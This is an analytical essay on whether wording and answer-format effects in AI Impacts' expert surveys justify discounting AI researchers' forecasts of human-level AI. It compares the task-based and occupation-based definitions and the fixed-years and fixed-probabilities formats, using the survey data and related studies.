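# Do framing effects and inconsistent answers justify discounting surveys of AI researchers on AI timelines?

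## What the surveys ask and the argument for discounting them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually the ability to do whatever human workers can do. Forecasters build timelines from computing-power trends, prediction markets (where people bet on events) and expert opinion. The longest-running effort to collect expert opinion is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

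The results depend heavily on how AI Impacts words the question. In 2023, one group of researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group from the same pool, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Some critics infer that AI researchers have no settled view on timelines, and that outsiders should give their consensus little weight.

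### Who takes part, and why people cite the results

AI Impacts writes to everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues and whose email address it can find. For the 2016 wave, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The 2022 wave drew on the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), expanding the mailing list to about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that each participant could claim $50 and that 2,778 people answered at least one question.

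Each respondent estimates when AI will be able to do only four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment site from scratch. Other questions cover the arrival of human-level AI, the chance of a sudden acceleration in progress, how good or bad the consequences will be, and how much society should prioritise safety research. Each person gets a random subset of the questions, which keeps the survey short. The wording is also random, so each pair of wordings works as an experiment. Two large random groups will hold much the same opinions, so if their answers differ a great deal, the wording is the likely cause.

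The survey has had a lot of attention. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the paper on the 2016 wave was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines about the 2023 results focused on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. TIME's September 2024 profile, *Katja Grace*, credited her with giving the public some sense of how AI researchers think about the future. Analysts of AI timelines also use the survey's dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents the survey's 2047 date alongside prediction markets and computing-based models whose central estimates fall in the 2030s.

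The survey team claims less for the numbers than the headlines did. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" in the *FAQ*. The 2016 team had already worried that experts might be unable to foresee progress at all, and cited Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. As counterevidence, they cited the regularity of long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, similar trends within parts of AI, and the fact that an average of many predictions can be much better than a randomly chosen person's prediction.

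### Two events and two answer formats

ESPAI defines human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The 2026 review contradicts the second instruction by describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

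The 2016 team adapted this demanding definition of HLMI from an earlier survey, where a machine only had to perform most human professions as well as a typical person. Surveys with looser definitions should therefore give earlier dates, other things being equal.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others the FAOL question. Each of them also received one of two answer formats, and kept it for the whole survey. For HLMI the formats ran, in substance, as follows:

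- *Fixed probabilities:* In how many years will the chance that HLMI exists reach 10%? 50%? 90%?
- *Fixed years:* What is the chance that HLMI will exist in 10 years? In 20 years? In 40 years?

In either format, the respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Someone with a settled opinion would give different points on the same curve in each format. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues therefore call the formats "logically equivalent", but they report that respondents did not treat them that way. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format yields more accurate predictions, so they averaged over both, and later waves of the survey also combined them.

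### From three answers to a 50% date

Three points do not make a forecast for every year, so the survey team draws a smooth curve through them. The curve belongs to a family known as the gamma distribution. If t is the number of years from now, the gamma density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where k controls the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the denominator scales the total probability to 1. The area under this density from 0 to t, written F(t), is the probability that the event has happened by year t. For each respondent a computer searches for the k and θ that bring F(t) as close as possible to the three answers, by the usual criterion of least squares: it makes the sum of the squared misses as small as it can.

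A hypothetical respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 3 and θ = 9.35 passes within one percentage point of all three answers. The curve also gives probabilities for years the question left out, so it can be used to predict this person's answers in the fixed-years format. If they were perfectly consistent, they would have answered about 9% for 10 years, 36% for 20 and 80% for 40.

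A gamma curve is suitable because it starts from zero today and allows a long tail of late dates. But every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so the fit treats each respondent as certain that HLMI will eventually come.

The team averages the n respondents' curves at each year to get the aggregate forecast: F̄(t) = (1/n) · ΣFᵢ(t). The survey's 50% date is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would name. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI arriving within 20 years at 80%, 50% and 2%. The middle person's 50% date is exactly 20 years away, but the mean of the three chances is only 44%, so the group's 50% date falls later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgements that other analysts could make differently.

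In the 2023 survey, the aggregate curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and individual respondents' curves were much further apart than those twenty years. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the 2022 band, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn against reading this as greater agreement among respondents. The band narrowed because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average more precise.

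| When researchers answered | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the latest wave. The dates for the first three waves come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and those for the latest from Portfolio, a Hungarian news site. AI Impacts did not publish the latest wave until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 as the HLMI date of the 2022 wave, but both the journal article and AI Impacts' own summary have 2060. The 2016 FAOL date also varies slightly between sources, as the original paper put it 122 years ahead, which would make it 2138. These differences of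 a year or two are small compared with the gap between the two right-hand columns.

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT launched. The mailing list had grown in the meantime, but authors from the newly added venues had similar opinions to NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors, so the change of sample probably does not explain the jump. The FAOL date moved 28 years further into the future before it began to come forward.

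### Four terms

A framing effect occurs when people's answers change because the question changed in a way that should not matter. For example, a shopper might buy a yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" but not the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat".

A set of probabilities is incoherent if together they break the rules of probability. Suppose that a builder gives a 60% chance that a house will be ready by June and a 50% chance that its roof will be. The house cannot be ready without its roof, so the chance that the house will be ready cannot be above 50%. In ESPAI, the mismatch between HLMI and FAOL is between the averages of two groups. No single researcher gave both 2047 and 2116, so the mismatch does not measure how far individuals would contradict themselves if they faced both questions.

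Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain. Forecasts can be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, and still be poorly calibrated. An example is a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain every morning in a desert where it almost never rains.

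Discounting a source means giving it less weight in one's own forecast, and in the extreme case no weight at all. Suppose you expect a drive to take 30 minutes and a friend tells you 50. If you trust both estimates equally, you plan on 40. If your friend often guesses badly, you might give her estimate a quarter of the weight and plan on 35. If you ignore her estimate, you plan on 30.

### The argument in steps

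Critics tend to raise their objections to the survey separately. The blogger thezvi reviewed the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". A commenter beneath Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of any survey with such a low response rate, since researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened it. The comment concerned the risk questions, but a similar worry applies to timelines if people who expect human-level AI soon are more eager to answer. Together, the objections form an argument with four premises and a conclusion, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

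1. *Researchers' answers depend on wording that should not matter.* The evidence is AI Impacts' own randomised comparisons, of tasks with occupations and of fixed probabilities with fixed years.
2. *Few of the invited researchers answer, and those who do answer briefly.* Here the relevant data are response rates (15% in 2023), comparisons between people who answered and people who did not, the time that respondents spent (around a quarter of an hour), and how much thought they had given the subject beforehand.
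3. *Answers of this sort reveal no stable forecast*, that is, no opinion that the respondent already held and would express again under another wording. The evidence is indirect: how large the wording effects are, how much effort the answers took, and how closely new samples of researchers agree with earlier ones.
4. *Unstable forecasts are inaccurate.* Two bodies of evidence bear on this, namely research that compares forecasters' coherence with their accuracy, and ESPAI predictions that have come due. The 2016 respondents, for instance, expected AI to match people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026.
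5. *Therefore the researchers' consensus deserves less weight.* How much less depends partly on reanalysis of the raw answers, from which one can tell how far the 50% dates move under other reasonable ways of fitting and averaging.

Anyone with the survey data can check the claims about wording and effort, but "no stable forecast" is an inference from them that a defender of the survey can dispute. A researcher may have believed for years that HLMI is "some decades off" and still give different numbers when the question takes a different form. Her opinion would then be vague but stable, and it might be sensible to read her dates as a wide range rather than disregard them.

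The claim about accuracy is also complicated, because the consensus is an average. If some respondents err too early and others too late, many of the errors cancel, and the mean of 1,714 unreliable curves could still be a good forecast. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues hoped aggregation would have this benefit. But a framing effect doesn't cancel in this way, because it shifts the average of everyone who sees a given wording. Surveying more people only gives a more precise measurement of the shifted average.

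Whether the survey deserves "less weight" also depends on the alternatives. In the *FAQ* Grace argues that guesses about the future are unavoidable, since a government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on one. She grants that trustworthy quantitative models would be better, but thinks that where there are none, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. Her reply does not rebut any of the premises, but it does require the critic to defend an alternative. Weight taken from the survey has to go to a model, a market or the critic's own intuition, and any of these may be less accurate than the researchers.

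## Tasks or occupations: the gap of more than fifty years

The largest wording effect in ESPAI is between its two definitions of human-level AI, HLMI and FAOL. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so differences between the questions must explain why the FAOL dates are more than fifty years later than the HLMI dates. But the questions differ in several ways, and the comparison cannot show which differences mattered.

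### Why FAOL should come first, if anything

If HLMI exists, then by definition machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person. Every occupation consists of tasks. A veterinary nurse, for example, holds the dog still, reads the chart, calms the owner, and decides which of these to do next. Deciding and coordinating are tasks too, so machines can do the whole job. The same is true of every other occupation, so FAOL exists as well.

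The inference is weaker in the other direction because some tasks belong to no occupation, such as beating a friend at a board game that nobody plays for money. Machines might automate every job and still fail at one of those tasks, so FAOL is, if anything, the easier target. If H(t) is the chance that HLMI exists by year t and F(t) is the chance that FAOL does, then F(t) ≥ H(t) for every t, and the 50% date for FAOL should be no later than the one for HLMI.

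The definition of FAOL supports this reading because it describes doing an occupation as carrying out "the task", which treats an occupation as a kind of task. It also requires only that people could build the machines, whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. In the paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar". In their later article on the 2022 and 2023 waves, they write more cautiously that reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. This wording allows for respondents who don't think of a job as a bundle of tasks.

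Respondents have put FAOL much later in every wave. The table counts the years from each wave to its two 50% dates.

| Wave | Years to HLMI | Years to FAOL | Gap in years | FAOL distance divided by HLMI distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 120 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 69 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 18 | 74 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap has almost halved since 2022 because respondents now expect both events sooner. The ratio between the two expected waits has not narrowed, so the smaller gap is not a sign that respondents have started to treat the questions alike. Between 2022 and 2023, each wait shrank by a little over a third. Two groups whose dates differed by decades therefore revised their forecasts in about the same proportion in response to the same year of AI news. This single match could be a coincidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the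 idea that the FAOL answers are pure noise.

The gap also depends on the probability chosen. In 2023 the aggregate forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI in 2027 and of FAOL in 2037, only ten years apart. Adamczewski computed further points from the same curves: a 20% chance of HLMI in 2031 and of FAOL in 2051, and an 80% chance in 2110 and 2843 respectively. People have no considered opinions about dates that remote, which depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curves, so the gap is better measured in the answers people typed.

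### The raw answers

Adamczewski lists the 2023 answers as they were before any curve-fitting. Each cell in the table below gives the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile, so about 70% of answers fall between the first and last numbers.

| What the team asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2, 5, 20 | 10, 40, 100 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7, 20, 50 | 20, 70, 200 |
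| Years until a 90% chance | 15, 50, 100 | 35, 100, 500 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0%, 10%, 50% | 0%, 0%, 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4%, 30%, 75% | 0%, 2%, 30% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 10%, 50%, 95% | 0%, 10%, 60% |

The years in the last row don't match because of a mistake in an early wave, which the team has kept so that the waves stay comparable. The mistake favours FAOL, since respondents were given ten more years for it than for HLMI, yet their median answer was still 10%, against 50% for HLMI. The gap is just as clear in the fixed-probabilities format, where the median answer was 40 years for a 10% chance of FAOL and 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI.

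The mean is useless here because the team codes "never" as 100 million years, which raises the mean answer to the FAOL 50% question to 784,000 years. Around 390 people probably answered that question in that format, and three "nevers" would be enough to produce that mean. So the late median does not come from a large group who think full automation is impossible.

The percentiles also give a minimum for how many people the wording affected. Imagine that each researcher has two answers to the 50% question, one that she would give if asked about HLMI and one that she would give if asked about FAOL. The survey reveals only one of them. Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of the whole pool, so the following holds, apart from sampling error:

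- At least 85% of the pool would answer 50 years or less for HLMI, because 50 is the 85th percentile.
- At most 50% of the pool would answer 50 years or less for FAOL, because the median is 70.

The overlap is largest if everyone with an early FAOL answer also has an early HLMI answer, which accounts for 50 of the 85 percentage points. The other 35 points must come from people who would say "50 years or less" about HLMI and "more than 50 years" about FAOL. So at least 35% of respondents would have answered differently under the other wording, and in the direction that the logic rules out. If the two answer formats split each group evenly, the sampling error on this figure is five or six points either way.

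The true share could be far higher, even close to 100%, because the calculation counts only people whose answers fall on opposite sides of the 50-year line. It leaves out someone who would say 10 years for HLMI and 45 for FAOL but includes someone who would move from 50 years to 55, so the bound alone doesn't measure the size of the shifts. The medians of 20 and 70 years make it unlikely that most shifts are small.

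No one answered both questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual researcher contradicted herself. A researcher who saw the two definitions side by side might notice that one seems to imply the other and adjust her dates. Or she might keep the dates apart because she takes "task" and "occupation" to mean different things. Her answers would then be consistent forecasts of different events, and the gap would be a problem for anyone who reads the results as forecasts of a single event.

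### Did the two groups have different events in mind?

The survey told both groups to think of feasibility, not adoption. But "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines do all the work, and a hurried respondent could easily answer about that instead. The 2026 review of forecasting methods makes the same mistake. Adoption could plausibly take much longer than feasibility, because machines would have to take over every occupation, including those that law or custom protects.

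The other answers in the same block count against this explanation. FAOL respondents also estimated when four individual occupations would be automated, under the same instruction. In 2016 the median estimates ranged from 10 to 13 years for truck drivers and from 10 to 20 for retail salespeople, depending on where respondents had taken their first degree. Someone thinking about adoption would have had to expect employers to replace the world's truck drivers in little more than a decade. These respondents were more likely thinking about what machines could do, and it would be odd if they had changed their reading a few questions later. But the phrase "full automation of labor" appears only at the end, so they could have started thinking about adoption there.

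People may also think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". As thezvi points out, the HLMI definition covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. But the name is "high-level machine *intelligence*", and a respondent may picture a computer that can't do physical work. If she thinks robots will lag decades behind software, she will date FAOL much later than HLMI.

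But one of the four occupations is "AI researcher", a desk job. In the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate for this job was 80 years among respondents with European first degrees, 109 among those with Asian degrees and 124 among those with North American degrees. The estimates for surgeons, who work with their hands, were 31 to 46 years. Respondents in 2023 expected robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years. Physical work may well explain some of the gap, but these respondents did not treat it as the main obstacle.

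The word "task" may matter more. In machine learning, a task is usually a well-defined problem with a measurable score, such as labelling images or translating sentences. An occupation also includes noticing that something has gone wrong, deciding what the problem is, and taking responsibility for the result. A researcher who uses "task" in her field's sense could expect machines to master every task decades before they could replace a colleague. This would explain why the automation of AI researchers seemed so remote in 2016, since much of research is deciding which problem to work on. The survey's designers evidently did not intend this meaning, since they chose "every task" to make HLMI more demanding than earlier definitions.

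If some respondents read the FAOL question as much like HLMI and others read it as something far harder, their answers should fall into two clusters. Adamczewski found this pattern in the fitted curves. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents puts the chance of FAOL near zero and another puts it near 100%, while the HLMI curves never split so sharply. The split fits an ambiguous question, though people who agree about the question's meaning could also be this divided in their opinions. Part of the split may also come from the answer formats, since people who state probabilities for fixed years give later dates than people who state years.

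### What FAOL respondents had just been asked

Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The survey then asked them to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to give a date for that too. When they reached the question about "all occupations", they already had a date for a hard case and could not sensibly give an earlier one for FAOL.

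HLMI respondents had no such preparation. "Every task" is also a claim about the hardest case, but nothing prompted them to look for it. They may well have thought of a few typical tasks instead and estimated when machines could do tasks like those. The 2016 paper lists the questions in roughly the order respondents saw them, with the questions about human-level AI well before those about narrow tasks. So at least in that wave, most respondents probably answered the HLMI question before seeing a list of examples.

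One of the single-task forecasts fits this account. According to VentureBeat's report on the 2023 results, respondents put the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years ahead. The HLMI date was 24 years ahead. If solving such a problem is a task for human workers, HLMI requires it, so its date should not be later than HLMI's. But three years is a small difference between two averages, only about 250 people dated any one task, and problems nobody has solved are arguably not yet something human workers can do. The discrepancy is therefore only a hint that respondents did not think of the hardest tasks when they read "every task".

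The 2016 dates for automating AI research are much harder to dismiss. Respondents with Asian first degrees put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away. North Americans put them 74 and 124 years away. Both groups expected the automation of one occupation to come 50 to 80 years later than machines that can do everything. Only a subset of that wave's 352 respondents answered about occupations, so each regional figure comes from few people, but all three regions put the job later than the overall HLMI date of 45 years. People may also think their own work is unusually hard to automate. In 2023, respondents skipped the AI-researcher question more than any other, although AI Impacts reports that 90% of those who saw it answered.

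These answers also limit how much the "last job" question can explain. AI researcher was one of the four occupations, so respondents were already giving very late dates before they were asked to name the last job to be automated. Thinking about a concrete occupation seems to be enough to produce late dates. The published data do not show whether this is because of the word "occupation" or because a specific example makes obstacles easier to imagine.

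If the preparation made people think harder, FAOL is the more carefully considered forecast, and the more famous HLMI date is too early by the researchers' own judgment. It is equally possible that spending a few minutes imagining the hardest job makes people too pessimistic, in which case HLMI is the better guide. Either way, if six short questions can move an opinion by decades, the opinion was not very firm.

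### The disruption proviso

The survey asked only HLMI respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents were free to take into account that a pandemic or a world war could delay AI by decades. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's account of their 2012-2013 survey, quotes a similar proviso from an earlier questionnaire by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress".

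In principle this could reconcile the two sets of answers without anyone having misread anything. The HLMI answers would be chances *given* no disruption, and the FAOL answers would be chances all things considered. How likely would disruption have to be? Take the median answers for 20 years ahead, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, and treat them as the opinions of one person. Let N stand for "no major disruption in the next 20 years", and read the vertical bar as "given":

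P(FAOL) ≥ P(N) × P(FAOL | N) ≥ P(N) × P(HLMI | N)

The first step holds because FAOL without disruption is only one of the ways in which FAOL can come about. The second holds because HLMI implies FAOL. Putting in the numbers:

0.02 ≥ P(N) × 0.30, so P(N) ≤ 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.067

This person would have to be at least 93% sure that a catastrophe big enough to derail science will happen within the next 20 years. At ten years the result is absurd, because the medians of 10% and 0% are consistent only if such a catastrophe is certain within the decade.

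The calculation can be repeated with means, since medians from two groups are not really one person's opinions. The mean answers at 20 years were 34.7% and 12.3%, which puts the chance of no disruption at 35% at most, if people who expect disruption are as optimistic about HLMI as others. Disruption would still have to be about twice as likely as not. It is hard to believe that researchers think this when 68% of them thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. The no-disruption proviso may explain a few years of the gap. A respondent who sees a one-in-five chance of disruption might lower 30% to 24%, but not to anywhere near 2%.

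### A projection from the respondents' own fields

The survey contains a third route to a date for human-level AI, one that does not ask for a date at all. The team asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked in a field for T years and it has covered a fraction f of the distance, then at the same speed the rest will take

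T × (1 − f) / f

years. A researcher who has spent six years on speech recognition and thinks the field has come a quarter of the way in that time would get 6 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 18 years.

In 2023 the median projection was 19 years. Grace and colleagues compare it with the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI and the 93 years for FAOL. The projection does not account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been faster in the first. Accounting for it would shorten the projection.

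The projection rests on things that respondents know at first hand, which gives some support to the view that HLMI is their real opinion and FAOL is a quirk of wording. But 19 years is the figure for the *median* field, while HLMI needs every field to reach human level, including the slowest, and FAOL needs nearly as much. If the typical field takes 19 years and the slowest takes 90, then a date near 2116 for full automation follows. The projection may also share a weakness with HLMI, since its question is about ability in a single research area. Someone who reads "task" narrowly thinks of the same kind of ability when answering HLMI, and neither question reminds her of the parts of a job that no research area covers.

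The figures of 19 and 24 are close, so respondents' direct answers about HLMI fit their sense of how fast AI research is moving. This counts against the charge that they picked the HLMI dates arbitrarily, but it doesn't settle which of the two questions better captures what people mean by human-level AI. A writer who cites 2047 as the date when AI researchers expect machines to match humans has chosen one of those questions, and should at least mention that the other gave 2116.

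### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing comparison changes the definition, the proviso and the earlier questions all at once. A better experiment would vary them independently. Half the respondents would get the definition in terms of tasks, and the other half would get the definition in terms of occupations. A random half of each group would see the disruption proviso, and a random half of each resulting group would first answer the questions about four occupations and a last job (or, for the tasks version, about four tasks and a last task). In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, enough for about 310 in each of the eight groups. Every comparison could use all of them. For example, comparing everyone who saw the proviso with everyone who didn't would show its effect.

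To test for misreadings, the team could also add a sentence to some respondents' surveys explaining that physical work counts under both definitions and that a job counts as automatable even if no employer ever buys the machine. If the dates then converge, the original respondents were forecasting different events. The remedy would be to label the results correctly, and there would be little reason to trust the researchers less. If the dates converge only when both groups answer the same preparatory questions, the critics have a stronger case, because a few minutes of prompting was enough to change the forecast.

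Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would also help. Their first answers would repeat the existing comparison with new respondents. Their second answers would show how people respond once they have seen both definitions, and a comment box could collect their reasons. AI Impacts already does something similar on a small scale when it tests questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means.

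The December 2024 wave does not appear to have included such an experiment. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between waves to track changes over time, so it is reluctant to rewrite the questions that produce the gap. Portfolio's report on the wave mentions no new test of the gap. It says the survey team still finds the size of the difference unclear and thinks the definitions and the way the questions are asked may be part of the reason.

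## Dates or probabilities: how the answer format moves the forecast

AI Impacts' other randomised comparison avoids most of these ambiguities because it varied only the answer format. Everyone who answered about HLMI in 2023 read the same definition and the same proviso about disruption. Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format.

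The 2047 date that newspapers quoted combines answers from both formats, since AI Impacts gave each format to half of its respondents. The date would have been about 2040 if everyone had been given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and about 2057 if everyone had been given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

### One curve, two ways of reading it

In both formats, respondents are asked for points on the same curve of probability over time. To be consistent, a respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years has to answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

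This makes the format effect a clearer example of inconsistency than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. No reading of "task" or "machine" can explain why forecasts for the same event differ by a factor of two depending on whether the survey asks for a probability or a year.

The effect appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probabilities format, half of the respondents gave a 50% date within 20 years, so they thought HLMI was at least 50% likely by then. Respondents were randomly split in half between the two formats, so the median answer to "what is the chance within 20 years?" should also have been about 50%, but it was 30%. The median reached 50% only when the question was about 40 years.

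The other medians can be compared in the same way. In the fixed-probabilities format they were 5, 20 and 50 years, which lie close to a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9. Reading that curve at 10, 20 and 40 years gives the probabilities that someone who answered 5, 20 and 50 years should have given in the other format.

| Chance of HLMI within | Median answer, fixed years | Implied by the median dates, fixed probabilities |
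|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 24% |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% |
| 40 years | 50% | 81% |

The right-hand column is only a guide, because a set of medians may not match any one person's answers. But the shift is in the same direction in every row, and with roughly 850 people in each half, it is too large to be due to chance.

Adamczewski shows the same effect for a much more ordinary event, the point at which machines could do a retail salesperson's job. In the fixed-probabilities format, which asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers. In the fixed-years format, which asked for the probability by a given year, the median answer for 2043 was 50%. The median answer for 2073 was 90%, but more than 85% of the people asked when the probability would reach 90% named an earlier year. The effect is therefore not limited to distant, unfamiliar technology,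 since shop work is familiar and respondents expected its automation fairly soon.

A respondent who thinks HLMI may never come can easily express this in the fixed-years format, for example by answering 20%, 35% and 40%. In the fixed-probabilities format, she has to name a date for 90% or answer "never". This could distort the 90% answers and the curves the team fits to them, but it gives most people no reason to change their answer to the 50% question. Also, because respondents kept one format throughout, the comparison measures the effect of answering everything in that format, including any habits they picked up before the HLMI question.

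The combined forecast of 24 years is about 1.4 times the shorter distance, and the longer distance is about 1.4 times the combined forecast. Individual researchers differ much more than this. Among those who gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI, the 85th percentile was about seven times the 15th. But averaging cancels some of the variation between people and does not remove a framing effect.

### Every wave, and another team's survey

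The fixed-years format produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the December 2024 wave, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives only an HLMI date that combines the formats.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), by a different team, found that the answer format moved forecasts in the same direction. It covers a late-2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, with 289 usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. The survey used a less demanding definition than AI Impacts did, requiring machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It also randomised the format, with 10, 20 and 50 years as the fixed dates.

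They then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, on the logarithm of each person's 50% date. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570. The paper describes this as timelines that were 57% shorter, but a coefficient on a logarithm needs converting first:

e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

So the dates were 57% as far away, or 43% closer. The standard error of 0.195 gives a 95% range of roughly 17% to 61% closer, which includes the halving that AI Impacts found in 2023.

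Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this result to add that it would not be statistically significant under Holm's correction, a stricter standard that guards against chance findings when a study tests many factors. A chance finding is less of a worry here because the 2016 survey had already found an effect in this direction, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys found it again with many more people. The 2019 result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is hard to dismiss when three other surveys agree with it.

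Most respondents to the same survey gave consistent probabilities within a single question. Of the 310 people who answered the forecasting questions, Zhang and colleagues excluded only 12 for giving probabilities that fell over time, which would mean that HLMI is less likely to exist within 20 years than within 10. About 96% passed this basic test of coherence. The inconsistency appears between people who answered in different formats, and no respondent had the chance to notice it.

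Trends over time are more reliable than the dates themselves, as long as the answers being compared used the same format. Grace and colleagues tested the change between 2022 and 2023 using only respondents who got the fixed-probabilities format, and the HLMI forecast still moved significantly earlier (p = 0.0001). Even the 34-year forecast from the fixed-years half was shorter than the combined forecast from 2022. The answer format therefore did not cause the sudden move towards earlier dates after ChatGPT, even if it affects the dates themselves.

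In small samples, the trend can depend on the format as well. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people who had answered the HLMI question in both 2016 and 2019, each in the same format both times. Those given fixed years answered significantly differently the second time (p = 0.03), while those given fixed probabilities showed no sign of a change (p = 0.86). With groups this small, one result can easily be significant and the other not by chance, so this is not much evidence that the formats differ in how they register changes of mind. But if the researchers had used only one format, their conclusion about whether forecasts had changed would have depended on which one they chose.

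### What might cause the shift

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. Psychologists have studied several effects that could contribute. These effects would produce different patterns, so each is worth comparing with the survey answers.

**Anchoring on the dates.** People's estimates drift towards numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974) spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The fixed dates in the survey are far more relevant than the wheel's numbers, because respondents may reasonably assume the survey team chose them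 to cover the interesting period.

Anchoring on the fixed dates could explain the shift for the retail salesperson. Most people who had to supply dates named ones well short of 50 years, so a form that mentions 50 years might pull answers later. But anchoring doesn't explain the result for FAOL. People who had to supply a date for a 50% chance gave a median of 70 years, later than all three fixed dates (10, 20 and 50 years), so anchoring should have made FAOL seem closer. Instead, people given the fixed dates gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years, about half of what a curve through the other group's median dates implies. Anchoring may add to the effect for some events and reduce it for others, but it cannot be the general cause.

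Forecasts for narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, also suggest that the choice of dates matters. Zhang and colleagues asked about these in 2019 using horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years, instead of the 10, 20 and 50 years used in the 2016 survey. Aggregate forecasts were earlier than in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones, by almost 25 years for the novel and 29 years for the Putnam mathematics competition. They were earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, requiring that someone had publicly achieved the milestone and not just that a leading lab could. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may have caused the optimism about the novel, which is plausible. But half of the respondents had also just read a form on which ten years was the longest horizon, and the published comparison does not separate the two influences.

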